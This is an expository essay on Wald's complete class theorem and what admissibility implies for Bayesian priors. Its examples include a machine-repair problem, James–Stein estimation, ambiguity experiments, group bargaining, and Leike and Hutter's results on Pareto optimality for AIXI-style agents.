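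In 1971 Brown gave a condition for admissibility when estimating normal means. The formula for the posterior mean also holds for improper priors and for several quantities, where the correction that the rule adds to the readings is the gradient of log f. Brown's condition concerns a particle that wanders at random through the space of readings and drifts at each point by the correction for that point. When the corrections are bounded, the rule is admissible if and only if the particle is certain to keep returning to the region where it started.

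For the flat prior there is no correction, so the particle just diffuses. In one or two dimensions it keeps returning, but in three or more, where Stein's result applies, it eventually leaves and never returns. Some improper priors still give admissible rules in ten dimensions. One has density proportional to 1/|θ|⁸. Its total is infinite, but far from zero it pulls the readings inwards by about 8/|x|, which is just enough to bring the particle back. For large readings, the resulting rule is close to the James–Stein rule.

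### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy avoid improper priors by enlarging the number system to include infinitesimal and infinite numbers. A normal distribution with an infinite standard deviation K replaces the flat prior. It is a proper probability distribution in the enlarged system, and under it the expected loss from reporting x exceeds the minimum by d/(K²+1), which is infinitesimal.

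Their theorem applies to problems with non-negative losses and to rules whose risk is finite in every state. The competing rules are the deterministic ones and finite mixtures of them. A rule is extended admissible among these if and only if, for some prior in the enlarged system, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest that they achieve. The set of states need not be compact, and the risks need not be continuous. The comparison covers only rules carried over from the original problem, not the new ones the enlarged system makes possible.

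Extended admissibility is weaker than admissibility. The James–Stein rule dominates the rule of reporting ten readings as they are, but its advantage vanishes far from zero, so it is not better by any fixed positive amount everywhere. Reporting the readings is therefore extended admissible. This makes it Bayes in the theorem's sense, even though it is dominated.

To prove that a rule is admissible, Duanmu and Roy also assume that risks are continuous and that the prior gives the neighbourhood of every state a probability infinitely larger than the amount by which the rule's average risk exceeds the minimum. They claim that their normal prior meets the second condition for reporting x in two dimensions, but it does not, because both numbers are of order 1/K² and their ratio is finite. Reporting x is admissible in two dimensions, but the proof needs a different prior. The 2021 theorem of Duanmu,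 Roy and Schrittesser gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for admissibility.

### A forecasting problem with no admissible rules

Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, studies a forecaster who sees an endless sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet and gives probabilities for each next symbol. The states are the possible sources of the sequence, and any set of sources is allowed. The loss is the forecaster's average extra logarithmic loss per symbol, compared with someone who knows the source, in the limit as the number of symbols grows. Any finite total of extra loss therefore counts as zero.

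Suppose a forecaster has positive loss on some source. An equal mixture of its forecasts and those of someone who is sure of that source gives every sequence at least half the probability that either of them gives it, so the mixture's total loss is never more than one bit above either of theirs. Its average loss is therefore zero on the chosen source and no higher than the original forecaster's on all the others, so it dominates the original. If no forecaster has zero loss on every source, every forecaster can be dominated in this way, and Ryabko concludes that no rule is admissible in any such problem.

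The Bayes rules still form an essentially complete class. For any forecaster, Ryabko constructs a prior, concentrated on at most countably many of the sources, whose Bayes rule has no higher loss on any source in the set. One example is the set of all binary sequences in which a third of the symbols are ones in the long run. Always giving a one the probability 1/3 loses about 0.92 bits per symbol, and no forecaster can guarantee less. A mixture of countably many forecasters, each certain of one particular sequence, does equally well. There are no admissible rules here, so "every admissible rule is Bayes" is only vacuously true, but essential completeness is still a reason to use Bayes rules.

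*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) shows that a version of this result also holds for finite sequences. After n symbols, a suitable mixture's total loss exceeds the given forecaster's by at most about 8 log n on every source in the set. Both results assume that the set contains the true source. Ryabko reports that without this assumption, there are sets for which one forecaster does as well in the long run as the best member of the set, whatever generates the data, while every Bayesian mixture over the set does worse by a fixed amount per symbol on some source. He therefore advises choosing a set large enough to include the true source, even if that makes perfect forecasting impossible.

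### Other standards for a forecaster

Admissibility also implies little about long-run performance. Polson and Zantedeschi compare risk dominance with three other standards for predictive systems. The first requires a hypothesis test that runs as data arrive to keep its stated false alarm rate no matter when the tester stops. The second requires prediction sets to contain the next outcome with a stated probability and be no wider than necessary. The third requires a forecaster's average loss to approach, in every state, that of someone who knows the state.

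They prove that meeting any one of these standards does not ensure meeting another. In most cases they combine a component that does well by one standard with one chosen to do badly by the other, and they grant that the result "may appear definitional". A more informative case is a forecaster who is certain that a coin has a 0.3 probability of heads, and so forecasts 0.3 forever. This rule is admissible under logarithmic loss, because no other rule does as well if the forecaster is right. If the true probability is 0.7, the forecaster loses about 0.95 per flip on average, against 0.61 for someone who knows the true probability, and more data does not narrow the gap.

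### What is left of the slogan

With infinitely many states, an admissible rule need not be Bayes. Under the conditions above, it is Bayes, a limit of Bayes rules, or Bayes for an improper prior. Rules of the last two kinds can be inadmissible, as the example of reporting ten readings shows.

If an agent has finitely many possible observations and actions, these exceptions don't affect whether its admissible rule is Bayes, even when there are infinitely many states. The agent has only finitely many deterministic rules, and all its other rules are mixtures of them. For each state, the risk of each deterministic rule minus that of the admissible rule gives a finite list of numbers, so the hyperplane argument applies to these lists. If no weighted average of the lists had all its entries at zero or above, separation, repeated within the hyperplane if necessary, would yield a mixture that dominates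 the admissible rule. Some weighted average of finitely many lists therefore has no negative entries, and its weights are a prior under which no rule has a lower average risk than the admissible rule.

But the agent cannot ignore Stein's result. Suppose it estimates ten quantities with a normal prior of standard deviation 1,000 for each. The Bayes rule, which is admissible, multiplies every reading by 0.999999. If the true values are all zero, the Bayes rule's risk is almost 10 and the James–Stein rule's is 2. The Bayes rule has the lower risk only when the square root of the sum of the squared true values is between about 2,000 and 4,000, and then by at most 0.000004. Rounding the readings to a fine finite grid would hardly change these numbers.

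## Whether the prior in the theorem is a belief

Wald's theorem supplies a prior for an admissible rule, but it does not show that anyone believes that prior. An operator who repairs her machine when it is noisy and runs it when it is quiet makes the choices that are best if the probability of a fault is 0.2. The theorem establishes that her choices fit some such prior. It does not establish that she thinks about one in five machines like hers is faulty and would say so if asked, or that she made her choices by multiplying probabilities by losses and comparing the results.

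One of these claims can easily be true without the other. A relay that stops the machine for repair whenever a microphone picks up a noise matches the operator's choices but has no opinion about machines. The operator may well have an opinion, yet repair the machine when she hears a noise only because her employer requires it.

An *as-if representation* describes choices as optimal for some prior and loss, without any claim about what goes on inside the agent. Nehring (2016) holds that a representation theorem should redescribe a class of behaviours compactly, not explain them, though he grants that theorists often pick a representation because it suggests a psychological story. A forum post, *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)*, describes the theory that grew out of Wald's result as proving that rational agents "act as if they had a prior distribution and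 a loss function", which makes no claim about their beliefs. But the post goes further when it presents Wald's theorem as a result that might persuade a frequentist to prefer Bayesian posterior distributions to confidence intervals. A posterior distribution represents an opinion about the unknown quantity, and a frequentist whose rule happens to fit a prior has no reason yet to adopt the corresponding opinion.

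### Weights that come after the outcome

A commenter under *Complete Class* objected that a weighted sum can match a result it didn't produce. The commenter's example was Nash bargaining, John Nash's solution to how two people should divide the benefits of cooperating. It selects the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over what each would have without an agreement.

Suppose two people can agree on any outcome in which the first person's gain plus twice the second's is at most 12, and they choose the one that maximizes the product of their gains, which is 6 for the first and 3 for the second. This outcome is Pareto optimal, so by the separating hyperplane argument it also maximizes a weighted sum of the gains, with weights of 1/3 for the first person and 2/3 for the second. The bargainers never used these weights, and the weights don't single out the outcome they chose,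 since every division on the line from (12, 0) to (0, 6) has the same weighted sum of 4.

If the two gains can instead add up to 12, Nash's solution is (6, 6) and the weights are 1/2 each. Equal weights would give the first person everything in the original problem, and the original weights would give the second person everything in the new one. So Nash's procedure fits a pair of weights in each problem, but the same pair can't fit both.

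The weights can be computed only once the outcome is known. Diffractor points out in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* that the proof lets us work out from the outcome alone how much each person counts. In Nash's solution, the weights are inversely proportional to the gains, so we need to know that the gains are 6 and 3 before we can say that the second person counts double. Che and colleagues relate their successive rounds of weights to a sequence of generalised Nash bargains, so the same outcome can be reached either by applying weights or by bargaining.

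The commenter added that the objection also works against Bayesianism. Demski replied that he basically agreed, and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy would suggest. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, since nobody can improve on (6, 3) for both people, and the as-if description still works for that one problem. But weights inferred from one bargain will give a wrong forecast of the next, and a prior inferred from one of an agent's decisions may fail in the same way.

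### Prior and loss come as a product

Even if an agent does minimise an average, its choices do not determine which prior it uses. In the machine example, suppose both losses in the faulty state are multiplied by 10, to 100 for running the machine and 20 for repairing it. Moving from always run to repair on noise now lowers the risk for a faulty machine by 64 instead of 6.4, and still raises the risk for a sound one by 0.4. These changes balance when the odds that the machine is faulty are 1 to 160, instead of 1 to 16.

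| | Original losses | Faulty-state losses × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| P(faulty) for which repair on noise is best | 1/17 to 1/2 | 1/161 to 1/11 |
| One matching pair of priors | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| The same pair after a noise | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Best action after a noise | Repair | Repair |
| Best action after quiet | Run | Run |

An operator with the original losses and a prior of 0.30 makes the same choice in every situation as one with the larger losses and a prior of 0.041. The average risk contains the prior and the loss only as a product, π(θ)L(θ, a). Multiplying the losses in one state by a positive number and dividing that state's weight by the same number therefore does not change which choice has the lowest average risk, even after the weights are rescaled to add up to one. Dominance does not change either, because it compares risks only within a state. Both operators use the same likelihoods,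 so they multiply the odds of a fault by 4 when they hear a noise, but they start from different odds.

Knowing the repair bill is not enough to know the loss, because the loss measures how bad the bill is for her. If a fault also means late orders and an empty bank account, each pound she spends in that state may hurt ten times as much. Offering her a bet on the machine would not reveal her belief, because the winnings from a bet that pays out when the machine is faulty would also be worth ten times as much to her. She would bet as if the probability of a fault were 0.30 while believing that it is 0.041.

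Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, and it also affects Savage's theorem. Savage derived a prior from a person's preferences and showed that it is unique, given the utilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces this uniqueness to the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms do not imply this assumption, and no choice could test it. Without it, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

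The statistician Herman Rubin built the point into a set of axioms in 1987. According to Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, Rubin wanted a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour and made his axioms as weak as he could, but ended up with Bayesian behaviour all the same. He began with the options that a person would choose from each set, allowing random combinations, and derived a utility function for each state taken as known. A further axiom, equivalent to Savage's requirement that only the states in which two options differ should affect the choice between them, then makes the overall utility a weighted sum of the utilities in the separate states. If Uᵢ is a utility function for state i, then so is aᵢUᵢ for any positive aᵢ. The overall utility is therefore

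U = Σᵢ πᵢaᵢUᵢ,

and choices reveal only the weight wᵢ = πᵢaᵢ. These weights need not add up to one. With finitely many states one can divide them by their sum, as in the proof of Wald's theorem, but that step is a convention and discovers nothing about the agent. Rubin thought that a person could be a Bayesian without separating the two factors.

Does the operator have a belief of 0.30, a belief of 0.041, or neither? *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft philosophy paper, argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, and applies this to state-dependent utility. On this view, there may be a fact about which prior is hers. An operator at 0.041 would be more surprised to find a fault than one at 0.30, and would give a different answer if asked, but both would make the same choices about the machine. One can also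 set the question aside. In the comments on *Complete Class*, Demski remarks that the justification is a Pareto-type argument whether one calls the weights probabilities or a "caring measure", meaning how much the agent cares about what happens in each state.

Bayesians disagree about whether people know their priors. As Wechsler tells it, Rubin thought that a person who follows the axioms has a true overall utility without knowing what it is, and that finding it exactly might take an infinitely fast and free computer. Bruno de Finetti, who founded the subjective theory of probability along with Frank Ramsey, held that a prior expresses a person's own belief, so the person must know it. On Rubin's view, a prior could therefore be something an outsider infers from a person's choices, but on de Finetti's view it could not, because a person who lacks the opinion has no such prior.

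### A prior that depends on the number of tosses

Statisticians usually fix the loss in advance, which avoids the trouble over losses. Even then, the prior that the theorem finds may come from the experiment rather than from the person's beliefs. Hoff (2013) works through a standard example in *Minimax estimation*. Someone with no opinion about a coin tosses it n times, sees x heads and estimates the probability θ of heads. Her loss is squared error, and she wants the minimax rule.

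Suppose she adds a imaginary heads and a imaginary tails to the count and reports (x + a)/(n + 2a). This is the posterior mean under a Beta(a, a) prior, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵃ⁻¹. It is symmetric around 1/2, and narrower for larger a. The risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias:

R(θ) = [nθ(1 − θ) + a²(1 − 2θ)²] / (n + 2a)².

Since (1 − 2θ)² equals 1 − 4θ(1 − θ), the terms in θ cancel when 4a² = n. With a = √n/2, the risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every coin. A Bayes rule with the same risk in every state is minimax, because a rule with a smaller worst-case risk would also have a smaller average risk under the prior, and the Bayes rule already has the smallest average risk.

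For 100 tosses, a is 5, the minimax estimate is (x + 5)/110, and its risk is 1/484. The sample mean, x/100, has a risk of θ(1 − θ)/100, which rises to 1/400 for a fair coin. The sample mean has the lower risk when θ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71.

For 10,000 tosses, a is 50. The Beta(5, 5) prior for 100 tosses gives a probability of about 47% to θ being between 0.4 and 0.6, and the Beta(50, 50) prior gives about 96%. These would be very different opinions about the same coin. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the first prior leads to an estimate of 65/110, or 0.591, and the second would lead to 110/200, or 0.55. The priors differ because the statistician planned a longer experiment, not because she learned anything about the coin. Each prior is Nature's best strategy in Wald's game for that number of tosses, the one that makes the problem hardest for her.

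The estimates for a single experiment do not determine a unique prior either. Hoff notes that after n tosses the posterior mean depends on the prior only through its first n + 1 moments, the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ⁺¹. For n = 100, a prior concentrated on 51 values of θ can match the first 101 moments of Beta(5, 5), and someone who held it would report the same estimate, (x + 5)/110.

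Changing the loss changes the prior even more. If we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that errors matter more for lopsided coins, the sample mean becomes minimax, and it is Bayes for the uniform prior, which treats every bias of the coin as equally likely. Under plain squared error, the sample mean is Bayes only for someone certain that the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. This is because the sample mean after a run of only tails is exactly 0, which is the best estimate only for someone who has ruled out every coin that can land both ways. Such a prior gives probability zero to any sequence with both heads and tails, so it does not constrain the estimate after a mixed sequence.

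No single prior fits both experiments, though many fit each one. The minimax estimates for 100 tosses determine the first 101 moments of the prior, including its mean and variance, and imply a standard deviation of about 0.15. The estimates for 10,000 tosses imply a standard deviation of about 0.05. An agent that uses both rules would therefore be a Bayesian with one prior for 100 tosses and another for 10,000. That could be reasonable if the number of tosses were itself evidence about the coin, for instance because people only bother with 10,000 tosses when they suspect a slight bias.

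To rule that out, suppose the roll of a die decides, with equal chances, whether she gets 100 tosses or 10,000. If she uses the minimax estimate in each case, her average risk is (1/484 + 1/40,804)/2, or about 0.0010453, for every coin. If she instead reports (x + 5.03)/110.06 after 100 tosses and the sample mean after 10,000, her average risk is below 0.0010445 for every coin. The gain is less than a tenth of a per cent, but it means that two rules, each admissible in its own experiment, are dominated as a pair once the two experiments form a single problem.

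She could avoid this by choosing the minimax rule for the whole problem, die included. But then her estimate after 100 tosses would no longer be (x + 5)/110, and would depend on the possibility that she could have had 10,000 tosses. Rubin had an axiom that rules this out, which Wechsler says he called "nature isn't against you". It requires someone who faces one of several problems, picked at random, to choose in each without regard to the others. A Bayesian who uses the same prior in every problem satisfies the axiom without being dominated.

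### Choosing without known probabilities

Economists see the same pattern in choices under *ambiguity*, where the chances are unknown. The standard case goes back to Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment that used a version of it. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Another holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person can bet on white, green or yellow and wins a prize if a ball of that colour is drawn from its urn.

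Many people bet on white, which wins 49% of the time. No prior supports this choice, because the probabilities of green and yellow sum to 1 and at least one of them must therefore be at least 1/2. Betting on white violates *subjective expected utility*, the economists' name for choosing whatever has the highest expected utility under one's own probabilities. The usual explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown chances.

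Howard Raiffa replied in 1961 that such a person should toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. This wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it dominates betting on white. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, generalises the reply. He imagines a "Waldian", who approaches decisions as Wald did. Her preferences may conflict with subjective expected utility, but she always chooses as if she were maximising it, even if she uses Wald's minimax rule.

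An example shows how both halves of this can be true. Suppose a Waldian maximises her worst-case chance of winning. If she is offered only white and green, she picks white, because the urn may contain no green balls. If she is offered only white and yellow, she picks white again. No prior fits both choices, because the first requires a probability of at most 0.49 for green and the second requires at most 0.49 for yellow. But each choice alone fits some prior. If she is offered all three bets, she tosses Raiffa's coin, which is a best choice for someone who thinks green and yellow equally likely.

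Now suppose she must make both pairwise choices in advance, and a coin toss will decide which one counts. Choosing white in both wins 49% of the time. Choosing green in one and yellow in the other wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so she switches to that, and her choices fit a single prior. Kuzmics and others have raised this issue about experiments that ask subjects for many decisions and pay them for one picked at random, since the subjects may be hedging, which would hide their ambiguity aversion.

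*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives an example that needs no coin. An asset will turn out to be worth either 1 or −1, and a trader can buy or sell one unit. He thinks the probability that it will be worth 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, and he judges each trade by its worst case. His expected value for the asset is between −1/2 and 1/2, and he doesn't trade at any price in that range. Economists have used this kind of reluctance to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

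Suppose, though, that he must place his orders before he knows the price, and that the price is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the value. One plan is to buy below −1/2 and sell above 1/2. Another is to buy at every price below 0 and sell at every price above it. With the second plan, he buys an extra unit a quarter of the time, at an average price of −1/4, and sells an extra unit a quarter of the time, at an average price of 1/4. On average, whatever the asset is worth, the extra purchases and sales cancel and he gains 1/8 more than with the first plan. The random price has the same effect as Raiffa's coin. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove, for a much more general market, that if no prior supports a limit order, then a single other limit order strictly dominates it.

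Both arguments require commitment. Once Raiffa's coin has landed heads, the person holds a bet on green with an unknown chance of winning, and if she dislikes such bets she will want to toss again or go back to white. A trader who waits to see the price will not trade in the middle range. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, question whether the coin toss is a hedge at all. It looks like one if she imagines the ball first and then averages over the coin. If she imagines the coin first, she finds an ambiguous bet under heads and another under tails, so the whole plan is as ambiguous as either of them. The order makes no difference to someone with a single prior, and Monet and Vergopoulos regard both orders as equally plausible in general. Wald's theorem assumes the ball-first order, because risk vectors average over the agent's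 chance devices within each state. Someone who imagines the coin first can therefore reject the theorem's comparison of rules without making an arithmetic mistake.

Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment on how people respond to the two ways of thinking. Some subjects had only the three bets, while others could also choose Raiffa's coin toss, which the experimenters would carry out for them. In some sessions, subjects first watched two short videos. One explained that the coin toss wins half the time whichever ball comes out, and the other explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Subjects without the coin option were invited to imagine a toss.

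| Share betting on white | Without the coin option | With the coin option |
|---|---|---|
| No videos | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) |
| Both videos | 58% (35 of 60) | 23% (13 of 56) |

After the videos, most of the subjects without the coin option chose a bet that no prior supports, even though they could have tossed a coin in their heads. Offering the toss as an option that others would carry out reduced the share to 23%, as you would expect if many people accept the hedge but cannot commit to it. Those 23% still chose a dominated option after hearing the case against it, and the order of events doesn't justify their choice, because the experimenters had told them that the coin toss would come after the draw. The groups were small, and Kuzmics and colleagues say they thought of comparing the two "both videos" groups only after seeing the data. So the as-if claim holds for agents that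 can randomise and commit, and whether a real agent can do so is an open question in each case.

### When the states are people

The proof of Wald's theorem also works when the states are people, as in the economic version that Che and colleagues give. Suppose that two partners in a workshop, Ann and Ben, must choose one of four policies, and that their losses are the same as the risks in the machine example, with Ann in the place of the sound state and Ben in the place of the faulty one. The policy that gives Ann a loss of 0.4 and Ben a loss of 3.6 is best for any weight on Ben from 1/17 to 1/2. This weight is how much Ben's losses count relative to Ann's, not the probability that Ben is the partner who really exists. Since the same proof yields both kinds of weight, it cannot be what makes the weights in the machine example beliefs.

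Demski gives the same reading in *Complete Class* and calls the result very similar to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that a group that makes rational decisions and accepts every Pareto improvement must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Demski regards Harsanyi's result as the best justification for utilitarianism. He also calls the shared mathematics a pun, and warns that two things can both be derived from Pareto optimality without being the same.

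Rubin's problem arises here in exactly the same form. If we multiply Ben's losses by 10, his weight for the same policy is between 1/161 and 1/11. We can't say how much the group cares about Ben without knowing whether a loss of 10 to him is as bad as a loss of 10 to Ann, and neither partner's own choices reveal that. According to Wechsler, Rubin did not separate the prior from utility because he saw passing from a known state to an uncertain one as formally the same as passing from one decision maker to a group.

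The theorem also doesn't require fair weights. The policy that gives Ann a loss of 0 and Ben a loss of 10 is Pareto optimal, and it is optimal for any weight on Ben of at most 1/17. A reader of *Complete Class* objected that utilitarians normally want everyone to count equally. Demski replied that Wald's theorem is likewise only an argument for having some prior, and that further considerations push real agents towards spread-out priors, as they may push groups towards equal weights. The analogy is reasonable, but most of the moral argument then comes from these further considerations rather than from the theorem.

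The AI researcher Andrew Critch studied what happens when the partners also disagree about the facts, in a paper that Demski summarises, *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose Ann thinks the machine will make a noise with probability 0.2 and Ben thinks 0.8, and they must agree in advance on what to do in each case. Any agreement that is Pareto optimal by their own expectations minimises a weighted sum of their expected losses. Changing the order of summation as for a Bayes rule gives

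Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ Pᵢ(x) Lᵢ(δ(x)) = Σₓ [ Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(x) Lᵢ(δ(x)) ].

After x happens, partner i's losses count with weight wᵢPᵢ(x), which is Bayes' theorem with partners in place of states. If they begin with equal weights, a noise gives Ben 80% of the total weight and quiet gives Ann 80%. Each expects to have 68% on average, so both are happy to sign. If both regard the noises as independent, Ben has over 98% after three noises in a row.

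These weights follow Bayes' theorem, but they aren't simply degrees of belief. If Ann had started with three quarters of the weight because she put up most of the money, a single noise would raise Ben's weight to 4/7. That figure combines her investment with his better prediction, and no one could work out either from the figure alone.

Demski grants that the arrangement may be too harsh. A partner with unusual values and bad predictions eventually loses all influence, even over matters he predicted well, because each person has only one weight. The argument for allowing this is that people should be free to bet away their influence. But someone who no longer gets anything from a group has no reason to keep cooperating with it, and Demski wonders whether a theorem of this kind could account for that.

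## How much the theorem rules out when any prior is allowed

Always running the machine is an admissible rule, and so is always repairing it, although neither rule depends on what the operator hears. Both are Bayes rules because the theorem allows any prior, however lopsided. If an operator gives a fault a probability of 1%, for example, hearing a noise raises it only to about 4%, still below the 20% at which repairing becomes worthwhile.

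Admissibility does not even require an operator to act on the prior she has. If she puts the probability of a fault at 0.6, she expects a loss of 6 from always running and 2 from always repairing, yet always running is admissible. Carlsmith (2022, *On expected utility, part 4*) makes this point with a farmer who wants only apples and is 99% sure that the farm is normal. Planting apples yields ten apples on a normal farm and none on a weird one, while planting carrots yields no apples on a normal farm and five on a weird one. Planting carrots has an expected yield of 0.05 apples, against 9.9 for planting apples, but no other policy does as well on a weird farm, so nothing dominates it. Dominance alone therefore gives people who already have probabilities no reason to maximise expected utility with them.

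In the machine example the theorem does exclude many rules, since only those on two sides of the risk set are admissible. With any other rule, the operator can lower her risk by moving some repairs from quiet occasions to noisy ones. If she makes a repair one percentage point less likely after quiet and one point more likely after a noise, her risk falls by 0.012 if the machine is sound and by 0.048 if it is faulty. But this helps only because a faulty machine is more likely than a sound one to make a noise, which the operator took as given.

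### Making the signal part of the state

Demski thinks that an argument for using probabilities should not begin by assuming some, and likelihoods are probabilities. *Complete Class* removes them by treating errors of observation as part of the world. A faulty machine that makes a noise 80% of the time becomes two possible worlds, one where the faulty machine makes a noise and one where it stays quiet. The state now determines what the operator hears, so every likelihood is 0 or 1 and the risk of a deterministic rule is its loss.

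| Rule | Sound, noisy | Sound, quiet | Faulty, noisy | Faulty, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always repair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair on noise | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Repair on quiet | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Repair on noise no longer dominates repair on quiet, which does better when the machine is sound but noisy or faulty but quiet. In fact, every rule is now admissible. Suppose the prior gives the four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, in the order of the table. After either signal, the probability of a fault is 0.2, so running and repairing both have an expected loss of 2. Every rule, including mixtures, therefore has the same average loss and is a Bayes rule for this prior. Because the prior has full support, no rule is dominated.

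Demski is right that likelihoods of 0 and 1 are a special case of the theorem, and that one can describe any situation this way. The theorem still holds in this problem, but it rules out nothing.

The theorem would still exclude some rules if worse actions were available. In the new version, each state contains only one signal, and the loss in that state depends only on what the operator does after that signal, so one can check each signal separately. A rule is inadmissible exactly when, after some signal, it prescribes an action that another action or mixture of actions dominates in the states compatible with that signal. Scrapping the machine, with a loss of 5 if it is sound and 2 if it is faulty, is still inadmissible after either signal, because repairing dominates it. But the operator's choice after a noise no longer affects which choices are admissible after quiet.

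Repairing on quiet is the right rule for a machine that hums when it works and falls silent when it breaks. The prior over the four states includes an opinion about whether the operator has that kind of machine. If we allow only priors under which working machines make a noise 20% of the time and faulty ones 80%, repairing on quiet is not optimal under any of them. The likelihoods thus constrain the prior, and the operator gets that constraint from knowing how her machines behave, not from dominance.

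### When every computable world is possible

The states can even include every world, or environment, that a computer program could simulate. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter used such a set to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a prior giving all these environments positive weight. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting for less. Value replaces risk, so higher is better. "Pareto optimal" means the same as admissible.

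*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved that a policy that is optimal for such a weighted mixture of environments is Pareto optimal, using the short proof for full-support priors. Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments contains all the computable ones.

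Their proof is by contradiction. If some rival policy dominates a given policy, the two must choose differently somewhere. The proof takes the first history, meaning a sequence of actions, observations and rewards, that both policies could have produced and after which they choose differently in a way that affects their value. It then constructs an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history whatever the agent does. At the point where the policies diverge, the environment gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action, and 0 forever if it takes any other. The two policies earn the same rewards up to that point, but only the given policy earns any afterwards. The rival is therefore worse in this environment and does not dominate.

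Suppose the operator decides about her machine every morning, and her policy is to repair it whenever it is quiet. A rival policy agrees with hers for nine mornings, then runs a quiet machine on the tenth. If the rival looks better in one world, there is another possible world where the first nine mornings go exactly the same way, but on the tenth a repair brings lasting good fortune and running the machine brings ruin. A different rival would need a different world. Leike and Hutter call these worlds "buddy environments", since in each one the policy does better than a particular rival.

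The environment in the proof is simple to program even if the policy is not computable, because the program needs only one finite history and one action. The environment also has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is equally trivial for much smaller sets of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) restates the theorem for any set that includes all environments with computable probabilities.

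Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with an example that Katja Grace suggested, in which someone stabs a pencil into their own eye. In some possible world, watching gods reward this as highly as possible, so every policy less committed to stabbing does worse there. If there are enough strange worlds, Carlsmith writes, Pareto optimality might come "basically (or entirely), for free". He still counts the theorem as a point in favour of expected utility, because in small examples it rules out much of what an agent could do.

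Requiring full support does not help. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a full-support prior that they call the *dogmatic prior*. It combines AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments with an environment that behaves like that mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again after the first deviation. This environment and the ordinary mixture have weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so nothing it observes can change their relative weight. If it deviates, its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε) of the maximum. So it follows the policy whenever the ordinary mixture gives the policy an expected future reward above ε.

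With ε = 0.01, the agent will keep to any computable policy that seems likely to earn more than 1% of the maximum. Suppose its task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the policy gets every third bit right. The agent will keep predicting only a third of the bits correctly, although it could get half right by tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward is unaffected by the threat and predicts as well as it can.

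For any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a prior that gives every environment positive weight and makes that policy the only optimal one on the histories it can produce. Another such prior makes all policies optimal. It corresponds to a world that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before they take effect, so no choice changes what the agent can expect. This prior is the counterpart of the one that puts the probability of a fault at 0.2 after either signal.

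Restricting the environments can restore some of the lost content. Leike and Hutter mention environments where the agent fully observes its situation and can always return to any situation it has left. If the agent also looks further ahead as time goes on, its policy approaches the best possible one in each of these environments. The threat of permanent ruin doesn't arise there, because the agent can always go back.

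### Two choices about one machine

When consequences are known, the theorem still rules out some behavior even without any likelihoods. Suppose the operator needs the machine for two jobs, hears nothing, and must decide before each job whether to repair it. A repair lasts for only one job and has a loss of 2. Running a faulty machine has a loss of 10 on the first job and 4 on the second, and the losses add up.

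| Plan | Loss if sound | Loss if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Run, then run | 0 | 14 |
| Run, then repair | 2 | 12 |
| Repair, then run | 2 | 6 |
| Repair, then repair | 4 | 4 |

Repairing on the first job and running on the second dominates running on the first and repairing on the second. The operator pays for one repair under either plan, and a fault does more damage on the first job. Each choice in the dominated plan is defensible by itself. Running on the first job is best if the probability of a fault is at most 0.2, and repairing on the second is best if it is at least 0.5, but no probability meets both conditions.

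The same point can be made without probability. On the first job, repairing would add 2 to her loss if the machine is sound and save 8 if it is faulty, and she declines. On the second, it would add 2 if the machine is sound and save only 2 if it is faulty, and she accepts. So she refuses to take on one unit of loss in the sound state to save four in the faulty state, but then takes on one to save one. To avoid dominance, she needs a single exchange rate between the states that fits both choices, and a prior provides one when the losses are fixed.

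Carlsmith describes a more general argument, which he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality. A trader values one apple at two oranges when she is at booth A, and at five oranges when she is at booth B. At A she gives up an apple for three oranges, and at B she gives up four oranges for an apple. She ends with the same number of apples and one orange fewer. The same argument applies if the fruit is replaced with tickets, such as "an apple if it rains" and "an orange if the sun shines", so she needs consistent weights for all the tickets, though these weights do not separate probability from utility.

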